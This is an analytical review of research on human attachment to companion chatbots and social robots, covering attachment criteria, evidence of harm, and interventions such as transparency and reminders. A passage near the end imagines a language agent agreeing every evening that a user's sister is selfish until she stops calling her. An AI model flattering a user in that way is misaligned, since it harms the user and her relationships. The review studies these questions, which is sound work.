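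## Do these bonds meet the tests for attachment?

When Luka removed erotic roleplay from Replika in 2023, users described grief, anger and loss. De Freitas interprets these reactions as separation distress, one of the four marks of attachment. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* instead compares them to withdrawal from an addictive habit. Users' posts fit both interpretations, since people may feel miserable and want back what they lost whether it was a source of security or a compulsive habit. Choosing between the interpretations requires evidence about what the companion did for its users before it changed.

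### The case for attachment

De Freitas argues that users of companion apps show all four marks of attachment unusually strongly. For *proximity maintenance*, the wish to stay close to the figure, he cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app every day, for minutes to hours. Some kept it open while they worked, and others talked to it over lunch or before bed. He also cites the survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except close family. The survey is better evidence than the interviews, because people can use an app every day without being attached to it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that two people can use an AI equally often when one merely enjoys it and the other relies on it to manage her emotions.

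His evidence is strongest for *separation distress*, because it includes real losses from the updates to Replika and ChatGPT as well as users' predictions of how much they would mourn.

De Freitas's main evidence for the *safe haven* is the experiments in which a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did. But the participants talked to the companion because researchers told them to, not because they were upset, so it may simply have been pleasant company. Two surveys provide better evidence. In one, 12 per cent of 1,060 American teenagers used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. In the other, 3 per cent of Replika users reported that the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. These people seem to have turned to an AI when they were distressed, though the surveys can't show whether any other chatbot would have helped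 as much.

De Freitas concedes that the evidence for a *secure base* is the most tentative. In a six-week study, students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students who had no app. In the survey of teenagers, 18 per cent practised social interactions with an AI companion. Another study found that people who saw their companion as more humanlike reported larger benefits for their dealings with other people. De Freitas notes that such studies rarely compare the benefits with those of other kinds of support. A more basic problem is that a secure base gives people confidence because they can return to it, whereas a teenager who rehearses a difficult conversation with an app may be using it only as a practice tool. De Freitas cites no study that checked whether people became bolder when their companion was available and more cautious when it wasn't.

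He expects attachment to companions to be unusually strong because they combine features he finds only separately elsewhere. They reply and seem to empathise, as people do, but they are always available and don't seem to judge. This is a good reason to predict strong attachment, but it isn't a measurement. The measurements support him most clearly when they compare companions with other technologies, and are mixed when they compare them with people or pets. Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their friends, but they expected to mourn a pet more, and a companion relieved loneliness only about as much as a stranger did. If companions drew stronger attachment than people do, they should relieve loneliness more than a stranger does.

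### What the questionnaires measure

The robot literature can't settle the question because hardly any of it tested for attachment. Mitchell and Jeon found no agreed definition to search by, so they looked for studies of human–robot attachment, bonds, rapport, friendship and companionship. Only four of the 30 studies they kept ran for two months or longer, and the subjective measures varied widely. According to Khan and Blagrove, nine studies drew on established questionnaires, including one each about romantic love, rapport with customer-service staff and attitudes to products. Another eight used original or unvalidated questions, and three adapted scales designed for pet owners. Mitchell and Jeon conclude that these instruments measure things associated with attachment rather than attachment itself, and that they often leave out whether the robot is a safe haven or a secure base. Khan and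 Blagrove compare this to asking people how they feel about cats in general to find out how they feel about their own cat.

Research on companionship is no more consistent. Banks and Li reviewed 71 works and counted more than 50 variables, though only 45 of the works were empirical. Thirty-one works defined the relationship they discussed, and just four of those defined it as companionship. Banks and Li propose defining companionship as a coordinated connection that people seek for its own sake, that unfolds over time and that they experience as positive. A relationship can meet this definition without being an attachment, since someone may enjoy a robot's company and never turn to it when frightened. Some attachments are unhappy, so they don't meet the definition.

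Questionnaires written for AI have not solved the problem. Khan and Blagrove point to two, both called the AI Attachment Scale, that appeared at about the same time and divide attachment into different components. One has a section on the secure base, but it records whether people feel that the AI plays this role, not whether they behave as if it does. *Positive psychology 4.0* treats an attachment-to-AI scale as proof that these bonds engage "the same neural architectures as human attachment", which only brain measurements could show.

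A high attachment score may not reflect a relationship. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* predicted that older adults' attachment to a robot would grow over repeated sessions, and measured it. Scores were low to medium and did not change significantly, although two people became highly attached and stayed that way to the end. The sample was small and the robot's role was mostly to teach, but scores should have risen if the questionnaire measured a bond that people build through shared experience. It may instead have measured an attitude that people formed early or brought with them.

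The evidence for addiction is no firmer. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* counts at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders, and cautions against treating intensive or habitual use as addictive without convincing evidence of harm and loss of control. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some scales may confuse emotional with functional dependence. A programmer who can't work when ChatGPT is down might get the same score as a widower who can't sleep without talking to it.

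*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found the same confusion in their definitions. One study from 2025 classed AI dependency as a form of behavioural addiction, while another from that year treated dependence as generally less severe than addiction. A third set out to study reliance but actually studied emotional bonding. Most of the 37 studies surveyed people only once, and more than half used students.

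### Khan and Blagrove's four questions

Khan and Blagrove propose to replace these scales with four questions about one person and one particular machine:

1. **Is there a tie to classify?** The person keeps up contact voluntarily after the novelty has worn off, considers the relationship important, and is distressed when she actually loses access.
2. **Is it selective?** She prefers this machine to an equally capable one of the same kind.
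3. **What does it regulate?** Its presence changes something in her body, such as her stress response.
4. **Does it give security?** She seeks it out under threat, or explores more when it is available.

An attachment requires a positive answer to questions 1, 2 and 4. Positive answers to questions 1, 2 and 3 define what Khan and Blagrove call an *affective social bond*, in which a particular partner steadies the person's body and feelings but need not be the one the person turns to. Their four other classifications cover ties that are neither, or that nobody has fully tested.

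| Classification | What researchers must have shown | Khan and Blagrove's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | A tie, selectivity and security | None |
| Affective social bond | A tie, selectivity and regulation | None |
| Affiliative preference | A tie and selectivity | AIBO owners who paid for repairs |
| Affectional tie | A tie only | Bomb-disposal operators; users of changed chatbots |
| Non-specific regulation | A bodily effect that may not depend on the particular machine | Care-house residents with Paro |
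| No relationship to classify | Too little to establish a tie | Toddlers who had a robot in class for five months |

Researchers can answer question 1 by observation, but the others need experiments. To test for a secure base, Khan and Blagrove suggest giving people a puzzle that is very hard or impossible to solve and timing how long they keep trying. People would attempt it without their own agent, with the agent silently present, with the agent encouraging them, and with an identical agent they had no history with. If their own agent is a secure base, they should persist longer when it is present, even silently, but not when the unfamiliar agent is.

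The test for a safe haven exposes a person to a mild threat and mainly measures whether she turns to her agent. A slower heartbeat isn't enough to show that the agent is a safe haven, because something warm and soft can calm a person who never reached for it.

Khan and Blagrove consider question 4 the easiest for most robotics laboratories to test, since the puzzle experiment needs little more than a camera. The experiment would work equally well with a language agent on a phone. So no great technical difficulty explains the lack of evidence about security, on which the whole dispute depends.

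Khan and Blagrove acknowledge that they sorted past studies less strictly than their full procedure requires. They failed the toddlers' study on question 1 because its researchers had not assessed distress at separation or whether the robot mattered to the children. But they passed the study of families who still had their robot after four years, which had not tested separation distress either. They also placed the AIBO owners generously in the table, since Sony was not selling a new model when the owners paid for repairs.

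### Bodies in some studies, relationships in others

The best physiological evidence and the best evidence of a relationship come from separate sets of studies. Khan and Blagrove put the Paro care-house study in the physiological group, along with two experiments on home robots. The relational group consists of Carpenter's research on bomb-disposal operators, the research on Replika and ChatGPT updates, and the four-year follow-up of families. No study has shown that a person both prefers one particular machine and responds physically to it differently than to another.

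Combining the results from the two groups doesn't show that anyone had both a bond with a particular companion and a measurable physical response to it. The elderly residents' stress readings improved, but the residents shared two robots, so the improvement doesn't show that any of them depended on a particular one. The Replika users missed a particular companion, but nobody measured their stress hormones. Robots may calm people who aren't attached to them, and people may grieve for companions that never had a measurable effect on their bodies.

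One of the home-robot experiments came close to testing for a safe haven. Nozawa and colleagues placed a robot with families for seven days, then staged a separation and reunion, a standard situation in research on children's attachment. The children touched the robot more during the separation. A child would do this with an attachment figure, but also with any nearby toy. A second, identical robot in the room would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. The experiment also compared children who had a robot with children who didn't, rather than the same child with and without one.

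All three physiological studies used robots that people could touch, so researchers have begun to answer question 3 in a limited sense for robots, but not for language agents.

### A bomb-disposal operator and a chatbot user

Khan and Blagrove cite Carpenter's later book for reports of operators who, after their robot was blown up, refused an identical replacement and asked for the original to be repaired. The best-known case, though, is a second-hand story about a robot named Scooby Doo.

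The operator has worked with the robot for months, the robot matters to him, and he is upset by a real loss. Voluntary contact is harder to establish because using the robot is his job, and under Khan and Blagrove's rules, contact doesn't count if the person needs the device for something else. Washing the robot after a mission is slightly better evidence of voluntary contact. Khan and Blagrove nonetheless accept that there is a tie.

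An operator's refusal to accept a different robot suggests that his tie to his own is selective, but question 2 remains untested because these refusals were reported in interviews after the event. He may also have had a practical reason to refuse, since Brady, one of Carpenter's interviewees, disliked learning a new robot's quirks. A fair test would offer the operator a choice between his own robot, fully repaired, and another that handled exactly the same way.

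Nobody has measured whether the robot calms him. Any working robot probably would, because it saves him from walking up to the bomb, so researchers would again have to compare the effect of his own robot with that of an identical one.

Question 4 is the most interesting one for the operator, because the robot protects him more literally than most attachment figures protect anyone. But a frightened child moves towards her protector, whereas the operator sends his robot away, towards the danger. He is safer because the robot works at a distance, which is different from finding comfort in its company. On the evidence, he has an affectional tie. If he still chose his own robot in a fair test, he would also have an affiliative preference.

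When a Replika user grieves after an update, her distress follows a real interruption, as question 1 requires. But the procedure applies to one person, and the forum studies pool thousands of posts, so the grief may come from one user and the years of daily conversation from another. Banks's study of the Soulmate shutdown is better here because the same 58 people reported both heavy use and their reactions to the loss.

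The update also gave the user a substitute for her companion, but her rejection of it doesn't show that the bond was selective. The substitute had the same name and face but refused to do things the old companion had done, and people reject a worse product even when they had no bond with the better one. Question 2 therefore remains untested, as does question 3.

It is more plausible that the companion user gets security from her chatbot than that the operator gets it from the robot. Khan and Blagrove remark that a distressed user at three in the morning is tired and alone, and tiredness is on Bowlby's list of conditions that activate the attachment system. If she turns to her companion then, she may be using it as a safe haven, but her grief doesn't show that she did so. Researchers could find out by asking users to report stressful moments as they happen and recording whether they opened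 their own companion, another chatbot or neither.

Khan and Blagrove therefore classify her bond, like the operator's, as an affectional tie. The shared classification means only that researchers have established the same limited facts about both bonds, which may work differently.

### Are the tests too strict?

Mitchell and Jeon state Ainsworth's criteria accurately but worry that applying them strictly would exclude much of what goes on between people and robots. They prefer a spectrum from weak to strong attachment. Khan and Blagrove agree that most ties to robots are weak, but they object to putting them on one scale because the parts of a relationship don't rise and fall together. For example, adolescents distinguish the people they turn to for security from the people they merely spend time with, and even infants don't reliably choose the caregiver who does most of the feeding and changing.

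Khan and Blagrove's argument is better for prediction. A single scale implies that a Roomba owner who kept growing fonder of his robot would eventually turn to it for comfort, and nothing in the evidence suggests that he would. Khan and Blagrove's lesser categories cover his fondness without implying this.

Strict tests can still mislead if people apply them only to machines. Psychologists routinely use questionnaires to study attachment between adults, and very few married people have solved puzzles beside their spouse and then beside a matched stranger. Under Khan and Blagrove's procedure, most marriages would therefore be rated "not tested" for security. Replika gets the same rating, which is a reason to run the experiment but not evidence that its users aren't attached.

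Lacking a body does not disqualify a language agent either. Khan and Blagrove cite research by Granqvist and colleagues, who argued that believers' relationships with God "meet the definitional criteria for attachment relationships". God has no body, but a believer may pray when frightened and face the world more bravely as a result. The precedent is useful because Granqvist and colleagues kept the criteria fixed and argued that these relationships meet each one, instead of relying on a general resemblance between God and parents.

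The precedent shows only that a chatbot could qualify. A chatbot may be a weaker candidate than God, because believers can think of God as always present, whereas a Replika user who has lived through one update knows that the company may release another.

### What people mean by "friend"

In a Canadian study described in *Living with a robot at home*, a resident was sad that an assistive robot he had used for video calls had gone. "I have a friend and he left," he told the researchers, adding that he had liked seeing people through the robot. Another resident had enjoyed virtual visits with his family through the robot but expected to manage perfectly well without it because he had a telephone next to his bed. The first man's sadness was real, but he may have missed the people on the screen rather than the robot.

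Calling a machine a "friend" can also mean that it worked properly. Khan and Blagrove discuss an experiment by Belpaeme and colleagues in which children chose a word for their relationship with a robot. The children who picked "stranger" or "acquaintance" were mainly those whose robot had malfunctioned. A Replika user who calls her companion a friend may mean something different, perhaps that she tells it things she tells nobody else.

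These meanings lead to different forecasts. If a robot was a friend because it connected someone to his family, a chatbot that can't place calls would not replace it, even if it talked warmly. If the robot was a friend because it was reliable, people should become less fond of a chatbot that keeps breaking down. An owner should miss the robot most when something else goes wrong only if it was a source of security.

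*What is Digital Attachment?* proposes a separate category for emotional bonds with responsive digital entities, distinct from both addiction and "robot intimacy". If bonds with language agents differ in kind from bonds with robots, robot research should predict them poorly. But neither a separate definition nor the shared word "attachment" can establish whether they differ.

So far, the evidence on robots and on language agents matches only on question 1. In both cases, some people keep up contact for months, care about the machine and are distressed to lose it. This supports a forecast that some users of any popular companion will miss it, but not that they will turn to it when afraid, because no one has shown that robot owners do. Researchers could run the puzzle experiment with both AIBO owners and Replika users. If only the Replika users persisted longer with their own companion, language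 agents would be providing a kind of security that two decades of robot research gave no reason to expect.

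## When does the bond do harm, and to whom?

A person can spend long hours with a machine and feel strongly attached to it without coming to harm. Someone who talks to Replika every evening and would grieve to lose it may also sleep well, see her friends and stop whenever she wants to. Her bond is unhealthy only if she loses control over her use, if the app takes the place of other people, or if it leaves her lonelier, more depressed or otherwise worse off.

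Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, apply a similar distinction to real conversations. They define *emotional overreliance* by how someone relies on an AI (compulsively, exclusively or in ways that reduce her autonomy) and *relational harm* by what happens to her through the relationship. Their annotators read 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from their own use of Replika or Character.AI. They found behaviour related to overreliance in 63.2 per cent of the conversations and signs of harm in 10.5 per cent, so counting all such behaviour as harm would give a rate of harm about six times too high.

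Transcripts can't show how common harm is. They contain only the harm that users mentioned, and a user who has stopped seeing her friends may never tell the chatbot. In addition, half of the chat histories with usable timestamps covered no more than a few hours.

### What robot researchers measured

Robot researchers rarely looked for harm. Their trials mostly measured benefits they hoped to find, such as less agitation, stress or loneliness, and often had only a few dozen participants. In care homes, residents typically met Paro in short sessions that somebody else organised. The Spanish dementia trial recorded more irritability with Paro, but irritability isn't necessarily a sign of too much attachment. Carpenter asked soldiers whether fondness for a robot changed their decisions, which would have been a serious harm, but could not check their answers.

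In studies that observed people's contact with others, robots seemed to increase it. Residents of the Japanese care house talked to each other more after Paro arrived, and families interacted more around Jibo. Both robots were in a shared room, where one person's interest in the robot gave others something to talk about. A chatbot on a phone in a bedroom doesn't prompt conversation in this way, so these results offer little reassurance about private use.

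### Chatbots against word games and strangers

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested for harm directly by randomly assigning 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a questionnaire on belonging and satisfaction with one's social life) or in how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. After one week and after two, the Replika group wanted company and support slightly more than the word-game group, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was gone by day 21.

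The result is reassuring about light use, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect. For security reasons, Guingrich and Graziano also asked the Replika users not to tell the chatbot anything sensitive, so the trial could have missed harm that comes from confiding in a chatbot.

Anthropomorphism mattered more than the overall result suggests. People who wanted company more on the first day later saw Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40), and people who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their relationships with family and friends (0.52). In a mediation analysis, anthropomorphism accounted for about 57 per cent of the link between wanting company and reporting a social effect. Guingrich and Graziano call this a possible cause for concern.

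The study's own data make this less worrying. The more humanlike people found Replika, the more they said it had *helped* their relationships, and this correlation rose from 0.61 after a week to 0.71 at the end. Yet anthropomorphism did not predict their social health scores, so the help they perceived did not show up in those scores. Some people may also just give high ratings to everything. Even in the group that played word games, people who attributed more of a mind to the game reported a larger effect on their social lives (0.33).

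A chatbot that does no direct harm can still take up time that someone could spend on something better. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among those who texted a student and by about 2 per cent among those who texted Sam, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Writing in the journal worked as well as texting Sam.

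Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so receiving empathy can't be the only thing that relieves loneliness over time. The students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the research, suspects that people also need the chance to care for someone else. A companion that claimed to need its user might provide a version of that chance, but Sam was only there to give support.

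The human pairs also had the advantage of having met, and a fellow student can invite someone to a study group, as Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. Most of the students were also not very lonely at the start. The researchers stress that the trial doesn't show that chatbots do harm. Talking to Sam improved students' mood, and they would have lost something only if they had talked to it instead of to each other. Because the researchers decided who talked to whom, they could not observe whether students would choose Sam over each other.

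Other long trials have not found clear harm either. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, people who used warm models ended up with the same emotional health as people who used cold ones. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a group that followed a structured plan of conversations with Replika and was less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months. But such a plan is closer to a course of treatment than to how most people use a companion app.

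### A year of chatbot use and loneliness

Researchers can't ethically assign people to years of heavy use, so they have to follow people who choose it. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey, 979 answered all four, and between 26 and 30 per cent reported social use each time. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, so many of these people may not have been looking for a companion.

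People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and similar in size. He compared chatbots to junk food but cautioned against calling the pattern a spiral, because something else in people's lives could have increased both isolation and chatbot use.

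The isolation score came from a single question. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer predicted a loss of connection. The evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier, though Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory.

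*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a shorter study of Chinese students, found similarly mixed results. Students who felt supported by a chatbot were later more anxious in social situations, and this anxiety predicted later loneliness. But in one of the two intervals, feeling supported also directly predicted lower loneliness. A model that separates changes within a person from lasting differences between people failed to produce a usable estimate.

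### Confiding in a companion

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Of these, 237 also donated their chat histories. Only 11.8 per cent gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51 per cent described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

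People whose main reason for use was companionship reported well-being 0.48 points lower (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70) than other users with the same intensity of use. The paper labels its coefficients standardized, but the baseline score of 4.57 implies that well-being stayed on its original scale.

Intense use and self-disclosure also had different associations with well-being depending on why people used chatbots. Adding up the paper's coefficients gives the difference in well-being that went with a one-unit increase in each:

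| | Main reason is companionship | Any other main reason |
|---|---|---|
| More intense use | –0.01 | +0.30 |
| More self-disclosure | –0.30 | +0.08 |

Companionship users who used chatbots intensely were hardly worse off than light users, but they lacked the higher well-being that went with intense use among everyone else. Disclosure is the more worrying result, because companionship users who confided more in chatbots had clearly lower well-being, whereas confiding in other people usually goes with greater closeness and well-being.

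Both patterns depend on how Zhang and colleagues identified companionship users. Neither was statistically significant when they went by how people described their chatbot instead of the main reason people gave for using it. When they used chat histories, the pattern for intensity was not significant either, and they could not estimate the model for disclosure.

The survey can't show that confiding in a chatbot makes people unhappy either, because unhappy people have more to confide. Of the conversations in which users disclosed the most, 60.8 per cent dealt with emotional distress and 18 per cent with suicidal thoughts. Such thoughts are more likely to be a reason for the conversation than a result of it. To separate cause from effect, researchers could randomly assign new users to be encouraged either to talk about their problems or to keep to lighter subjects, then compare the two groups'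 well-being months later.

### Who is most at risk?

In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people's loneliness on the first day did not predict how humanlike they later found Replika (a correlation of 0.03), but their wish for company did.

*Attachment anxiety*, a lasting fear of rejection that makes people crave closeness and reassurance, may be a better one. Heng and Zhang measured it in 504 Chinese adults who used conversational AI (*Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*). According to *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* (Petrova, 2025), anxious people who tended to see AI as humanlike reported more problematic use, such as failed attempts to cut back. Among people with little of that tendency, anxiety made no significant difference. This makes sense if reassurance comforts an anxious person only when it seems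 to come from someone.

In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 Chinese users and also found that those who saw their AI as more humanlike were more dependent on it (standardized coefficient 0.39). But the dependence measure included feeling understood by the AI, and the humanlikeness measure included the AI's apparent understanding, so some of the association is built into the questions. Both surveys questioned people only once, so the association may also arise because dependence leads people to see the AI as more humanlike.

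A different kind of insecurity may lead to closeness rather than compulsion. For *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 users of AI companions. Among people who keep others at a distance, the lonelier ones felt more intimacy with their companion, whereas among securely attached people the lonelier ones felt less. A companion may suit someone who wants closeness on their own terms. The survey shows who is likely to form a bond, but because intimacy isn't itself a harm, it doesn't show who will suffer from one.

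#### Isolated and older people

In Zhang and colleagues' survey, people with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, and they disclosed more to them. The link between companionship use and lower well-being was about as strong for them as for everyone else, although the estimate is imprecise.

Stanford University (2026) summarised the study differently, reporting that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small networks. But in the paper's figures, intense use went with *higher* well-being overall, and the link was stronger for people with smaller networks. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of having friends. It could equally mean that chatbots help most when friends are few, and one survey isn't enough to tell which reading is right.

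Results from older people fit the more hopeful view. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* covers 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou. Those who used AI for companionship scored 1.2 points lower on a short loneliness scale than those who didn't. The gap was 1.6 points among people with relatively few social contacts and 0.7 among those with relatively many. But among the 168 users, each additional point of emotional dependence was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness.

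One robot study also found the largest improvement among people with few social contacts. *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (Murayama and Takase, 2026) analysed 67 lonely people in Japan who lived alone and spent four weeks with a small talking robot. Their average age was 82. Their loneliness fell by 2.6 points on a scale from 20 to 80. The drop was about 2 points larger for each step down a three-step scale of social contact, which ran from at least four times a week to less than once a week.

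This resembles the Guangzhou result, but here human operators spoke through the robot, and families could use it to keep in touch. The people with the least contact may have gained most because the robot connected them with other people, which a companion app doesn't do. Murayama and Takase caution that they can't attribute the pattern to the robot because they did not compare the same people with and without it.

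#### Adolescents

Teenagers are still learning how to disagree with friends and make up afterwards, and a chatbot that never takes offence gives them little practice. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts apparently written by teenagers. The posts describe comfort and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations, but also chatbots that replaced friends and disrupted schoolwork. They also describe guilt and grief among users who knew the chatbot was artificial.

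These posts can't show how common such problems are among teenagers, because Namvarpour and colleagues searched for posts that mentioned attachment, distress or overuse, and a language model guessed the writers' ages from clues such as exams and parents. Individual cases can be grave. Nguyen and colleagues cite a lawsuit in which the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III alleges that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from offline activities before he died by suicide. A lawsuit can't establish how much a chatbot contributes to such a death in general, and neither can the experiments with adults, because none of them included a child in distress.

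### Roleplay, companionship and endless questions

Some chatbot users describe their use as an addiction. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments from such users and identified three patterns. In *escapist roleplay*, people lose themselves in stories they act out with the chatbot. In *pseudosocial companionship*, they treat it as a friend or partner. In an *epistemic rabbit hole*, they can't stop asking it questions. Users in all three groups can get exactly what they want with very little effort, which Shen and colleagues call the "AI Genie" phenomenon.

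Many of the accounts that Shen and colleagues collected match recognised signs of behavioural addiction, such as conflict with other parts of life and relapse after trying to quit. They found these accounts by searching for words like "addiction" and "hooked", so the sample can show what compulsive use is like but not how many users experience it. They consider such cases relatively rare.

Only companionship has a clear counterpart in robots. AIBO owners also wrote about their machine as a partner, although nobody reported that they struggled to stop playing with it. Roleplay requires a machine that can invent a story and play any part in it, so online games are a better precedent than robots. Endless questioning has no counterpart, because a Roomba or a robot seal can't answer, and it may not involve a bond at all. Someone who stays up until four in the morning asking ChatGPT about black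 holes has lost control of her use, but she might be just as happy with another chatbot. Her problem is a compulsive habit, and treating it as an unhealthy attachment would misdirect efforts to help her.

### What robots gave little warning of

A robot's limits also restricted how much people could rely on it. Paro went back to the nurse, and a Roomba returned to its charger. A language agent is available at any hour, including when friends are asleep. This could contribute to unhealthy attachment, but Dagnino and colleagues report mixed findings on whether constant availability is associated with problematic use. Seeing the AI as warm or sentient predicted problematic use more consistently. Availability may be a less consistent predictor because nearly every chatbot is always available, which leaves researchers with few users of less available chatbots for comparison.

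People also told robots few secrets. Those who talked with Pepper only answered a few questions that researchers had chosen. The Character.AI users who donated their chat histories to Zhang and colleagues contributed nearly 2,000 messages each on average, and they chose what to talk about and when to stop.

Unlike an AIBO, a language agent can also agree with its owner that her sister is selfish, and do so every evening until she stops calling her sister. A strong bond could plausibly end a relationship this way, but nobody has separated the effect of the agreement from the effect of the agent's warm manner.

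Soldiers and Roomba owners grew fond of their robots, which gave some warning that people would bond with machines meant for work. But soldiers didn't ask their bomb-disposal robots for personal advice, whereas someone using a general assistant can move from a spreadsheet to her divorce in the same conversation. In *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, Lindahl (2026) reports that many users of such assistants turn to them for emotional support within a few days, often without intending to, though she gives no figures. She describes work at Carnegie Mellon University by a team that includes Jodi Forlizzi, who earlier studied families with Roombas. The team is now reading court documents from cases of alleged harm, because companies keep most conversations private. These records can show how a bond with a work tool became dangerous, but they don't cover people who formed such bonds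 without being harmed.

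## Which measures have reduced unhealthy attachment?

No controlled trial seems to have shown that any measure helps people who are already unhealthily attached to a machine. Companies and lawmakers have acted anyway, though researchers still disagree about how much harm such attachment does. OpenAI has retrained ChatGPT to discourage emotional reliance, Character.AI has ended open-ended chats for minors, and New York, California and China have introduced rules for companion apps.

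Most of the evidence concerns outcomes that are easier to measure than unhealthy attachment, such as whether a chatbot gives better replies to lonely users or whether people feel less close to a robot. Users may depend on a chatbot as much as before even if its replies improve, and feeling close to a robot does no harm by itself. Better evidence would show that people regained control over their use, spent more time with other people or felt less distress, compared with similar people who went without the measure.

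### Telling children what a robot lacks

People were slower to hit a toy with a mallet after being told a little about its past, so briefly explaining what a robot lacks might weaken a person's bond with it. *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities* (Van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 144 children aged 8 and 9 at Dutch primary schools. Each child spent about 12 minutes with the robot NAO, which made small talk, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced.

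An adult sitting beside the children interrupted 14 times. With half the children, she explained that the robot had no human intelligence, self-awareness, emotions, identity or social understanding. After the story, for example, she said the story had been in NAO's computer all along, because robots can only say what is in their computer. With the other half, she talked about unrelated things, such as the dragons and wizards in fairy tales. Her two scripts were almost the same length, and NAO said the same things to all the children.

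| Children's rating of the robot (1–5) | Unrelated remarks | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Humanlike | 3.53 | 2.22 |
| Similar to the child | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| Like having another person there | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| Trust | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| Closeness | 3.89 | 3.75 (could be chance) |

The explanations greatly changed what the children thought NAO was, but had much less effect on how they felt about it. Trust, meaning the belief that the robot was kind and honest, fell by less than half a point. Closeness hardly changed, though the study was too small to reliably detect anything less than a medium-sized effect. Trust scores varied nearly twice as much among children who heard the explanations, so the explanations may have reduced some children's trust but not others'.

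Earlier attempts to demystify robots had changed even less. Van Straten and colleagues describe a study in which children still believed a robot had feelings and free will after watching someone program it. In another, it made no difference whether an adult introduced the robot as a machine or a friend. The researchers suggest that these studies mainly taught children that a robot isn't alive, which a child can accept while still believing it has a mind. On this view, an explanation has to address what the robot can think and feel.

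In *Transparent robots* (2023), also from the University of Amsterdam, the robot gave the explanation itself. Among 276 children aged 8 to 10, those who heard it say that it was a machine without human psychological capacities felt less close to it and trusted it less. A mediation analysis linked both effects to seeing the robot as less humanlike. This is a little surprising, because van Straten and colleagues had earlier chosen an adult to give the explanation, reasoning that children find an adult more credible and that a robot describing its own limits seems self-aware. The larger sample may have revealed a small drop in closeness that the earlier study missed.

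The effect isn't reliable, however. In a similar experiment with 168 children aged 7 to 10, a robot's description of itself didn't change how close the children felt to it or how much they trusted it. Letting them see that a person was controlling the robot made it seem less humanlike, but didn't change closeness or trust either.

In the two experiments that found an effect, children rated a robot they had just met, so the explanations may have slowed bonding. These experiments can't show how an explanation affects a bond that a child has had for a year. Lower trust is also a mixed result, because it could protect a child from a robot that sells things but make it harder for a robot to teach the child to read.

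### Reminding adults that a chatbot is not human

New York and California now require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human, on the theory that remembering this will make people less dependent. Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University dispute this in an opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

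Reminding people that a chatbot isn't human may not reduce their attachment and could even strengthen it. People in relationships with chatbots already know what their companion is and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them, tease them or turn a whole school against them, and confiding in a companion tends to increase closeness.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that reminders could hurt people. Some users are already sad that their main source of comfort isn't human, and someone who feels isolated may feel more alone when reminded of this. In the most extreme cases, they warn, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. They expect less risk when the conversation is less emotional, and want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them.

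Their argument gives good reason to doubt that reminders work, but less reason to think they do harm. No experiment seems to have compared long-term users who receive reminders with those who don't, so neither the benefit nor the harm has been tested. Reminders might also correct the growing belief in AI consciousness that Kirk and colleagues found among people who used warm models.

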